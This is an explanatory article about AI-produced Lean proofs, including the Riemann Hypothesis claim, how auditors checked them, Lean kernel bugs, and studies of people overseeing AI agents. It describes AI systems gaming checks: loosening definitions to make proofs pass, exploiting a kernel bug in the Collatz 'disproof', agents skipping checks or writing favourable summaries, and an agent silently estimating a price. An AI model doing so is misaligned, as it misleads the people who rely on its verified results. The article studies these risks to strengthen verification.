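A person may have little to read even when a proof is very long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that a program compared the statement Claude proved with Mathlib's and found that they matched. Mathlib's statement is a few lines long and experts have reviewed it, so a person can check it in minutes.

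Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, says roughly that certain topological features of a shape described by polynomials come from smaller shapes also described by polynomials. To state it in Lean, somebody must first define the map that takes each smaller shape to its topological feature, and much else. Buzzard cites a version proposed for *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures written in Lean. That version depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

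The company Axiom Math has announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. By this theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Most sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. Axiom's statement uses definitions from Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI systems.

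| Theorem | Size of the code | What a person has to read to check the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | a few lines in Mathlib |
| Classification of finite simple groups | over 250,000 lines imported just to state it | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | no proof exists | over 10,000 lines |

At a minute per line, one person would need about 93 hours to check the 5,600 lines and about four working weeks to check the 10,000 lines. A minute is not long to check a definition that may contain an error as easy to miss as the zero in Fermat's theorem. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

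According to TauCetiProject, Tau Ceti's AI reviewers are instructed to look for faulty formalizations and for vacuous statements, which are true only because nothing meets their conditions. This should catch some errors, but the reviewers may share the misunderstandings of the systems that wrote the code.

### Is a proof evidence for its statement?

Buzzard remarks that the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its code proves the statement. A proof rules out many errors in the statement. If one of the 26 definitions described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and could have no valid proof. Similarly, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that the formal statement excludes zero.

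A proof can't reveal errors that make the theorem easier to prove. If one of Tau Ceti's definitions were loose enough to admit extra groups, the list would be too long but would still include every simple group. If the definition of "simple" were too strict, fewer groups would need to be on the list. That is how Avigad and his students could prove their theorem about primes with a definition that no integer satisfied.

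The evidence is also weaker if the same AI system writes the definitions and the proof, because changing a definition may be the quickest way to make a failing proof succeed. It also matters whether people already believed the theorem. Mathematicians accepted the classification long before Axiom formalized it, so a proof in Lean is no surprise. If an AI system submitted a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a loophole in the 10,000 lines would be one of the first explanations to consider.

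Short theorems about the definitions would make the sporadic groups easier to check. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and no other simple group has exactly that many. If Lean checks that Tau Ceti's version is simple and has 7,920 elements, then it is the right group, however complicated its definition. The other 25 have distinctive sizes too. A person would then need to read 26 short statements, plus the definitions of the infinite families, instead of all 5,600 lines.

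### Compiling 13 million lines

Buzzard's second question is not trivial for large projects. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

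In principle anyone can repeat such a check, but few mathematicians have a machine like that, and Buzzard had to borrow one from the company whose claim he was testing.

The project was huge because Claude also had to formalize much of the theory behind the proof. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that Claude proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days and used about 29,500 of them, with only occasional high-level guidance from people. In an earlier attempt, the agents lost track of the project's state, according to Mereja. They succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that many agents can work without overwriting each other's results.

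A project can compile without proving its main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to confirm that the build includes the file containing that theorem, because Lean doesn't check files left out of the build. It also tells them to check that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it reveals an added axiom or a `sorry` anywhere in the proof. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, teaches students to use this command to tell a complete proof from a conditional one.

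The command does not reveal assumptions written into the theorem's statement. If the code proves "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then there are infinitely many primes of this kind", the list of axioms still looks normal. Only someone who reads the statement will notice the "if". All these checks also assume that the kernel is sound. A bug was found in it in 2026, so cautious users also run independent checkers.

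In November 2026 Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically applied his tests to OpenAI's papers. He had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail, and anyone was free to apply the tests.

### Should AI systems formalize all of mathematics now?

Some AI enthusiasts want to formalize all known mathematics as quickly as possible. Avigad and six colleagues, including Buzzard and Johan Commelin, share the goal but object to the haste. Mathematicians did not seriously doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming it again taught them little. In the group's view, formalizing such a theorem is valuable if people can use the result to generalize other results, find connections and improve their definitions. To do that, they need a library they can read.

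The group's clearest example is from February 2026. A team of mathematicians was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions when a company, Math, Inc., used AI to finish first. The team found that cleaning up the AI-written code wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and redid the work, still with plenty of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues also expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value. Buzzard had praised the code in September and said that such work was now "robust enough to be built upon", though he is continuing his own formalization of a more modern proof. The two judgements are compatible because Claude's agents did build the later parts of the proof on the earlier ones, but mathematicians may still prefer not to build on any of it.

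The group fears that a bad library would do lasting damage by discouraging people from making a good one. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," they write. Whether the damage would last depends on how hard bad code is to replace. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician who uses AI to formalize his own papers says the quality of the code improved dramatically between February and November. If that continues, AI systems may soon be able to clean up their earlier code, and the sphere-packing episode will be a poor guide. Bad definitions would be harder to replace than bad proofs, because changing a definition can break everything that uses it.

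Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness alone is sometimes worth having. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluids. They call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that it is correct, and the Lean version is a key reason. But according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, mathematicians are debating whether the solution answers the original question, and Lean can't settle that debate. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean like a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation that others can follow.

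Axiom makes the case for formalizing mathematics quickly. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta reports the company's announcement that its agents have formalized the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. The agents turned about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean, roughly eight times the size of Mathlib. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom says researchers who wanted to check new work in this field with Lean previously had little to build on. Terence Tao has said more generally that having more formalized proofs makes it possible to formalize more. Waiting for people to write such a library by hand would delay all the work that depends on it.

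Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, agrees with the critics that bad early choices make a library hard to extend. She says one of Axiom's Lean experts first taught the agents good taste and they later acquired it on their own. People outside Axiom will have to test this by using the library. They have one advantage over readers of OpenAI's papers: the Stacks Project is public and written by people, so anyone who knows a chapter can compare its definitions with the Lean version. Thousands of later results that use a definition would also probably expose many of its errors, but any error that survives may affect all of those results.

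When Taylor only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he lets a model write the Lean code with little supervision. When he wants to explore a proof or a field, he still uses AI but guides the definitions and statements himself. He thinks human-led formalization to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem. One of his collaborators created a library for their field, and with AI it covered the core theory within two months.

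Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI systems had formalized his own papers correctly. He already knew what his theorems were supposed to mean, which is the hardest thing for a reader of OpenAI's manuscripts to find out.

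## A proof too long to read: the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean

Taylor could judge the Lean code that AI systems wrote for his papers because he already knew his theorems and their proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. He knew exactly what the theorem claimed but did not fully understand the proof.

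### Primes and zeros

The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already found a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number. For one million, it gives about 78,627, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The true count is 78,498, so the formula is off by 129. If the hypothesis is true, this error can't grow much faster than the square root of the number. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that for any x from 2,657 upwards the error would then be less than

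$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For one million, that limit is about 550. If the hypothesis is false, the error must exceed the limit somewhere, though perhaps only at numbers too large to test.

Riemann's own version is about the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, and people usually picture it as the point (a, b) in a plane. Its real part is a. A zero of a function is an input for which the function's value is 0. The zeta function has easily explained zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and infinitely many others that determine the error in Gauss's formula. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version for a complex number s is:

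$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

In words, if s is a zero of the zeta function and is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then its real part is ½. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean functions must return a value for every input, so the statement excludes 1.

### Four pages and 175,187 files

On 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website with a Lean library and no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments to explain them. The library also contains a proof of the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences like 3, 7, 11, 15 and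 so on.

The note gives only an outline of the argument. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar hypothesis in a setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His proof differentiates polynomials to find their multiplicity, a measure of how strongly they vanish at a point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so Alpöge needed a substitute and settled on a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In a passage of the note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is √X when the argument deals with primes up to X.

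Mint (2026) quotes the mathematician's admission that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he was least familiar with higher-rank automorphic forms, the field much of the machinery comes from. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* mentions a footnote in which he warns that his account of Claude's part, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He referred doubters to the Lean code.

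The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. Three days later Alpöge said it was a joke. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he explained that he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to this problem. He also conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Some readers thought he was backing down, but IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports that he was puzzled by that reaction and said he was not questioning the proof.

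Mathematicians had good reasons to be wary. False proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, some by distinguished mathematicians. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* covers the "simple proof" announced in 2018 by Atiyah, a winner of the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize. His proof never won acceptance. Alpöge's employer had also gone public the day before his announcement, though he said the cynical interpretation of the timing was false. But because his proof was in Lean, outsiders did not have to judge his motives or reputation.

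### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's kernel had accepted an invalid proof four months earlier, so running the kernel once over the whole library was not enough to settle whether this proof was valid.

According to the Collatz conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote a post-mortem, and skybrian quotes much of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

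The cause was a missing check in Lean's kernel, not a flaw in the logic that the kernel implements. Lean users can define data types with parameters, such as lists, which can hold numbers or words. For some definitions nested inside others, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. If the data did not use a parameter, the auxiliary definition omitted it, and the kernel never checked the expression the user had supplied for that parameter. A meaningless expression there was enough to derive a contradiction.

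Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the fault, because Lean's front end checks each definition before it reaches the kernel and would have rejected the bad expression. To trigger it, a program had to send the definition directly to the kernel. A mathematician seems unlikely to do that by accident, so the fault gave little reason to doubt the theorems people had already proved. It mattered for code from a source that might be looking for loopholes, such as an AI system rewarded for producing accepted proofs.

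Using a second checker had not helped either. Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Lean's kernel and nanoda did have different bugs, but the proof was designed to exploit both. Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version Kumar used had a bug that made it accept that expression. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version had been out for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

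A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its code for this kind of definition was translated from the kernel's. The number of checkers that accept a proof therefore matters less than how independently those checkers were written.

In the release notes for the repair, Lean (2026) warned that the fault could make even Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, accept an invalid proof, and told users to update nanoda as well. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, promised to pay for more testing and more independent checkers. A week earlier, according to another Lean release note, Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a third problem, outside the kernel, that made Lean display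 an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. This problem was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Alpöge used. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs too.

### The audit, step by step

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who had urged caution about OpenAI's 722 papers, began testing the library on the day of its release. Sutherland (2026) recorded each check and its result, as of 22:05 UTC that evening, in the public log of *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

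He first compiled the library's 175,187 files, with no errors. He also compared the compiled Mathlib files with the official ones, and all 8,322 were identical byte for byte. This rules out a doctored Mathlib in which, say, the zeta function was redefined as something simpler.

He then listed the axioms that the five main theorems depend on. They are only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a `sorry` or an added axiom.

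Neither step is conclusive for untrusted code. Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might put a theorem into a compiled file without the kernel checking it. Sutherland therefore ran leanchecker, which uses the kernel to recheck every theorem and definition in the compiled files. It accepted all of them. The recheck mattered because, as Maier notes, some of Alpöge's code skips the usual front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. The Collatz file had also skipped those checks to get its bad expression past Lean, though Lean 4.33.1 already contained the fix.

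For the remaining checks, Sutherland exported the proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes. The file lists definitions, statements and proofs but contains no program that could run, so malicious code in the library can't interfere with a checker that reads only the export. If such code had tampered with the export itself, the checkers would still have to find a valid proof in it. Using several checkers guards against a fault like the one in July, which exporting can't prevent because the bad definition would be in the file too.

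| Checker | Input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker (Lean's kernel) | compiled files | accepted all 175,187 | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled files | accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second try | finished about 21:55 UTC |
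| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | full export | declined | |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | full export | still running | |

"Declined" means that a checker stopped without a verdict, not that it found an error. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined because they don't support one kind of definition that the proof uses. The newest con-leche supports it and accepted the proof. Lean4lean had to retry five files because it reached its step limit during some long calculations. It passed them when Sutherland raised the limit, which gives a checker more time to finish but doesn't change its rules for what is valid.

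Unlike the other checkers, con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. This proof assumes only that set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does. It therefore also guards against a flaw in Lean's logic, which would affect every other checker equally. Users presumably still have to trust the compiler and the computer that runs the checker.

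On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier found that the kernel runs on Sutherland's page had still not finished the next morning. Someone else may have completed one. The discrepancy matters little because leanchecker had already passed every file through the same kernel.

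### Is it Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis?

The main theorem in Alpöge's library has the type `RiemannHypothesis`, but a library of 17 million lines could define something else under that name. The communities therefore wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, each confirmed that the theorems in the library have exactly the same statements as those in the challenge file.

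People still had to decide whether Mathlib's statement is the right one, but they were in a much better position to do so than with OpenAI's papers. Experts had written the definition of the zeta function for human use before this proof existed, so Claude could not adjust it to suit its proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the definition entered Mathlib as part of a larger project that also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A faulty definition would probably have caused problems in that project.

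There is also a way to test the result without reading anything about the zeta function. Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about ordinary whole numbers. If σ(n) is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, then for every n greater than 5,040:

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln\ln n$$

For n = 5,040, the left side is 19,344 and the right side is about 19,237, so the inequality narrowly fails. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization of Robin's theorem to prove the inequality in Lean. Anyone who knows what a divisor is can check that statement. The combined result had passed a complete Comparator run by 22 November, while the run on the original theorem was still in progress. Since Comparator checks everything a theorem depends on, the completed run presumably covered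 the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis too.

### Checks run with Claude Code

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a model from the company behind the proof also helped test it. An agent can use the wrong settings, skip a check or write a summary more favourable than the results. This would be a serious weakness if Sutherland's page were the only evidence.

The agent can't affect a checker's result for a given file, though, and other people can run the checkers themselves. Sutherland published the export with its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character would almost certainly change the hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they tested the same proof. To confirm that the proof passes, somebody has to repeat the check. According to the communities' statement, dozens of people compiled the library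 and obtained the same export, and Maier mentions a build in a sandbox without network access that also reproduced it. Some of these people may have used Claude as well, but agents working for different people would all have had to hide the same failure.

Many university departments could also repeat the check without asking Anthropic for anything. With the export, con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of what Buzzard's borrowed machine had when he compiled the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

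Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero". Buzzard was more cautious at first and said he was waiting for the Comparator run.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, again with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, while the other has about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day, and his tools found no errors. Sutherland's checks also succeeded.

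The short versions add a little to the evidence that the proof is real. A proof that relied on a kernel bug could probably be shortened much further, since a contradiction proves any theorem in a few lines. Gopinathan needed only three days to find the contradiction in the Collatz file.

They also show that Alpöge was right about the garbage. The length of the 17-million-line proof reflects how Claude's search went much more than how hard the theorem is. But a mathematician still wouldn't read 76,000 lines of Lean to learn why the hypothesis is true.

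### Turning the code into prose

Anthropic had released an earlier result about the zeta function differently. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found something new in the attempt, wrote a paper about it, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the argument while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. People therefore knew what that proof contained before its release, whereas they had to find out what was in the November proof afterwards.

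Rubinstein wrote an exposition, also using AI (Claude, Codex and Gemini). Its second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

A group at the University of Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević produced what seems to be the first written account of the entire proof. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says that at least ten summaries, including his group's, appeared within a day of the release, but that they covered perhaps 15 to 20% of the argument, and only superficially. The difficulty was the construction of one complicated object, the "theta tower", which his group had to uncover layer by layer. Several dozen AI agents worked on it for four days, while mathematicians gave them several hundred prompts to stop them getting lost. He estimates that a professional mathematician could now read and check the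 whole proof, but would probably need several years.

The group also noticed that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić. Neither name appears in the Lean code. Lean requires a proof of each fact but not a record of where it came from, so a reader who wants to know which ideas are new has to work that out separately.

Lean has not checked any of this prose. If an AI system misdescribes a step, the written account can be wrong even though the code is correct. Readers can only be sure by comparing the two, which few people will do for a proof of this length.

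A third approach is to explain part of the argument well and leave out the rest. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which builds on the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein, gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from an estimate of a certain sum over primes. As the abstract states, the paper does not derive one of the bounds that this estimate needs, so readers must look elsewhere for a full proof of the estimate.

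Some people understand the outline and others have worked through particular parts, but nobody claims to understand the whole proof in the published accounts from early December. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, said the same to the BBC.

### The million-dollar prize

Mathematicians have accepted the proof partly on an informal basis. Slijepčević says they already accept that it is correct, and none of the experts quoted after the certification disputes this. A new proof of this importance would normally take months to check, but this one took about a day.

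Formal recognition will take longer. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It is unclear whether a Lean library on a personal website counts as publication, and as of December no journal had published a complete account. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the announcement historic but said the institute had made no decision about the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era."

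Those rules assume that people read a proof and then come to agree on it. The two-year wait gives readers time to find mistakes, and Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why that was sensible. After he presented it in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap that took another year to repair. Lean would have rejected a proof with that gap. A waiting period is still useful for a Lean proof, but mostly because it gives people time to explain the proof.

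Alpöge's announcement prompted Alessandro Masullo to release the 940-page manuscript of his own proof, which he had already been working on. Unlike the Lean proof, it is a conventional text that specialists can read, but Masullo says it has gaps.

### What is an unread proof worth?

Reading the proof adds little for anyone who only needs the result. Mathematicians have proved a great many theorems of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then ...", and they can now remove the "if". This depends only on the hypothesis being true, and Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, counts this confirmation of a century's work among the main benefits. Mathematicians can also remove the "if" from results that assume the version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not from those that need more general versions, which Alpöge expects to prove later.

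Buzzard had argued before the announcement that mathematics already gets by without complete understanding. In *'Proof by intimidation'*, he told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and added, "And that's fine." In the same article, Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal suspects that even some famous human proofs contain errors, so a proof that experts have read is not necessarily safer than one that Lean has checked. The four-colour theorem is also a precedent, because mathematicians gradually accepted its 1976 proof even though it relied on a computer to go through cases that nobody could check by hand.

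The comparison with the 20 authors is not exact, because every part of their work has somebody who can explain it, answer questions and notice when the same idea would work elsewhere. On 20 November, some parts of Alpöge's proof had no such person. The four-colour proof is a closer comparison, but people devised that argument and left the routine cases to the computer, whereas Claude supplied some of the main ideas in Alpöge's proof.

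Those ideas are what most mathematicians wanted from a proof. Maynard was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found the way it happened "slightly unsatisfying". Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, had hoped for a dictionary between branches of mathematics whose connections are only partly known. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls this dictionary "something like a Rosetta Stone", but says only a proof that is both correct and understood would provide it. Alpöge thinks the hypothesis ought to have a simple proof. He takes many truly hard steps in an argument as a sign that mathematicians don't yet have the right framework.

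Slijepčević hopes the long proof will help people find a better one. He says there are several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis, each missing a piece, and that an idea somewhere in the Lean code might supply one of those pieces. Somebody would first have to find the idea and recognize where it fits.

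## What experiments show about people who work with provers

People can lose track of a proof when a program has written part of it. In 2014 Bernhard Beckert, Sarah Grebing and a colleague held focus groups with users of Isabelle and of KeY, a program for verifying Java code. They found a gap between users' understanding of a proof and the proof the prover had built. *QED at Large* reports that participants preferred provers whose proofs are intuitive and whose steps they can understand.

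Beckert and Grebing, in *Interactive Theorem Proving*, explain how the gap arises. A user plans a proof in a few large steps, then runs an automatic strategy, which takes many small steps and stops when it can do no more. The user then has to work out where the prover is in the plan. This is difficult if the strategy has applied too many rules, or if the result is unexpected because the plan was wrong or one of its steps was too coarse. Beckert and Grebing suggest that a user who keeps inspecting the proof without acting has probably run into the gap.

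They then watched nine intermediate or expert KeY users try to verify a method that removes one element from an array. Almost all used, or said they would use, a feature that hides the prover's intermediate steps. When the prover got stuck, some ran the automatic strategies again before looking at the details. Others said they would delete steps back to a point they understood and continue by hand.

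These observations fit the explanation, but they come from only nine users of one program, so they can't establish how common the gap is or how much time people lose to it. Beckert and Grebing had also built a feature that shows how a formula in the proof came about. This should narrow the gap, but they had not yet analysed whether it helped.

### What users report and what they do

de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís and colleagues surveyed users of Coq (now Rocq) in February 2022 and received 466 responses. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* (2025) calls this the largest survey of proof assistant users so far. Experience made a significant difference to which tools, libraries and editors people used, so a tool that suits experts may not suit beginners. According to Zimmermann (2022), in *Summary of results from the Coq Community Survey 2022*,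 the organizers advertised mainly on Coq's own forum, chat, mailing list and website. People who had tried Coq and given up would probably not have seen the survey, although they could say most about what makes it hard to use.

*QED in Context* is an observational study of 30 people doing their everyday work in Coq and Lean. According to *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts using F\* and Verus, it found that users try something, read the prover's response and try again, and that they rely heavily on outside resources. *What's in a Proof?* also describes an earlier study that recorded Coq users for a month. In more than 75% of proof attempts, the users had to rewrite their initial definitions or specifications before the proof could succeed. The F\* and Verus experts often revised their specifications too.

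These users revised their definitions often, which is normal. If an AI agent does the same, approving a formal statement at the start of a project is not enough, and a person has to check the version that the agent finally proved.

### Formalizing with and without AI

Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would like to use AI and tested what happens when they use it (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*).

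The survey ran in October and November 2025. The researchers received 40 responses and excluded nine, mostly because the person had no experience of formalization. Of the 27 people who gave a meaningful answer about future ways of working, 18 wanted to keep high-level creative or strategic control, and four never wanted to use AI. Nineteen wanted AI to take over core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using it to discover proofs. Apparently, more people were happy to hand over the translation into Lean than wanted help with the ideas.

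The two-thirds figure is rough. Even a random sample of 27 answers would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and this sample was not random, because Collins and colleagues recruited through the social network X, mailing lists and teachers of Lean courses. They also had to sort free-text answers into categories, which they acknowledge took some subjective judgement.

In the trial, which ran from May to August 2025, seven participants each received six problems with written proofs and had to formalize both the statements and the proofs in Lean. They worked on three problems during a week without AI tools and three during a week with any tools they liked, and the researchers chose at random which week came first. An attempt counted as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

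AI tools raised the probability of a correct result by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). Participants took about seven minutes longer per problem with the tools, but the interval runs from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower, so the effect on speed is very uncertain. Nobody solved the geometry problem, with or without AI. Much of its difficulty lay in proving that a certain point exists, which a person looking at the diagram would take for granted.

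Some of the gain may have come from better search. The tools included LeanSearch, which finds library theorems from plain-language descriptions, and one participant called it the main thing they missed in the week without tools. The trial can't separate the benefit of finding a theorem from the benefit of having AI write the proof.

The grading also revealed statements that participants had formalized wrongly and then proved, though the paper doesn't report how many. A related error involved the problem of finding all solutions of 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15), which are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. A participant proved that every solution has this form but not that every number of this form is a solution. The proof was valid, but the same kind of theorem could be proved for an answer that includes too much, such as all whole numbers.

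### Three ways of working

Five of the seven participants wrote most of the Lean code themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. Collins and colleagues describe two of them, one a beginner, who regularly rejected suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Both correctly formalized a problem about covering a board with dominoes, which is easy to solve on paper but awkward to state in Lean.

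One participant left most of the work to AI. For the problem about 12x ≡ 9, this person pasted the task into ChatGPT and Claude and spent about an hour copying their code into Lean and Lean's error messages back to them. Later the participant told Copilot to "finish this" and, over five minutes, accepted seven of its eight suggestions outright. This was the only problem the participant got right, and it took about three times as long as average.

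The seventh participant mixed the two approaches and used nine tools. On the same problem, this person had one model draft the statement, asked others for proof steps and a rewrite, and then obtained a complete proof. Thirty seconds later, the participant began deleting large parts of it, and then wrote a much simpler proof with little help.

The study doesn't establish that people do better when they stay in control, because the participant who relied most on AI also had limited experience of Lean and mathematics. One person's results can't separate the effects of relying on AI from those of inexperience. Collins and colleagues had also examined only some of their 80 hours of recordings.

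Both studies predate the widespread use of coding agents. Participants copied code and error messages between programs by hand, which agents now do themselves, so the trial can't show how much current AI systems help. In the large projects of 2026, agents wrote nearly all the Lean code, and people had to decide whether to accept it.

### Finding errors in an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an AI agent's work, though not in mathematics. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser and logs what it does.

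In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer. Participants found the detailed log long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary and asked participants to judge whether the agent's answers were correct.

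| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

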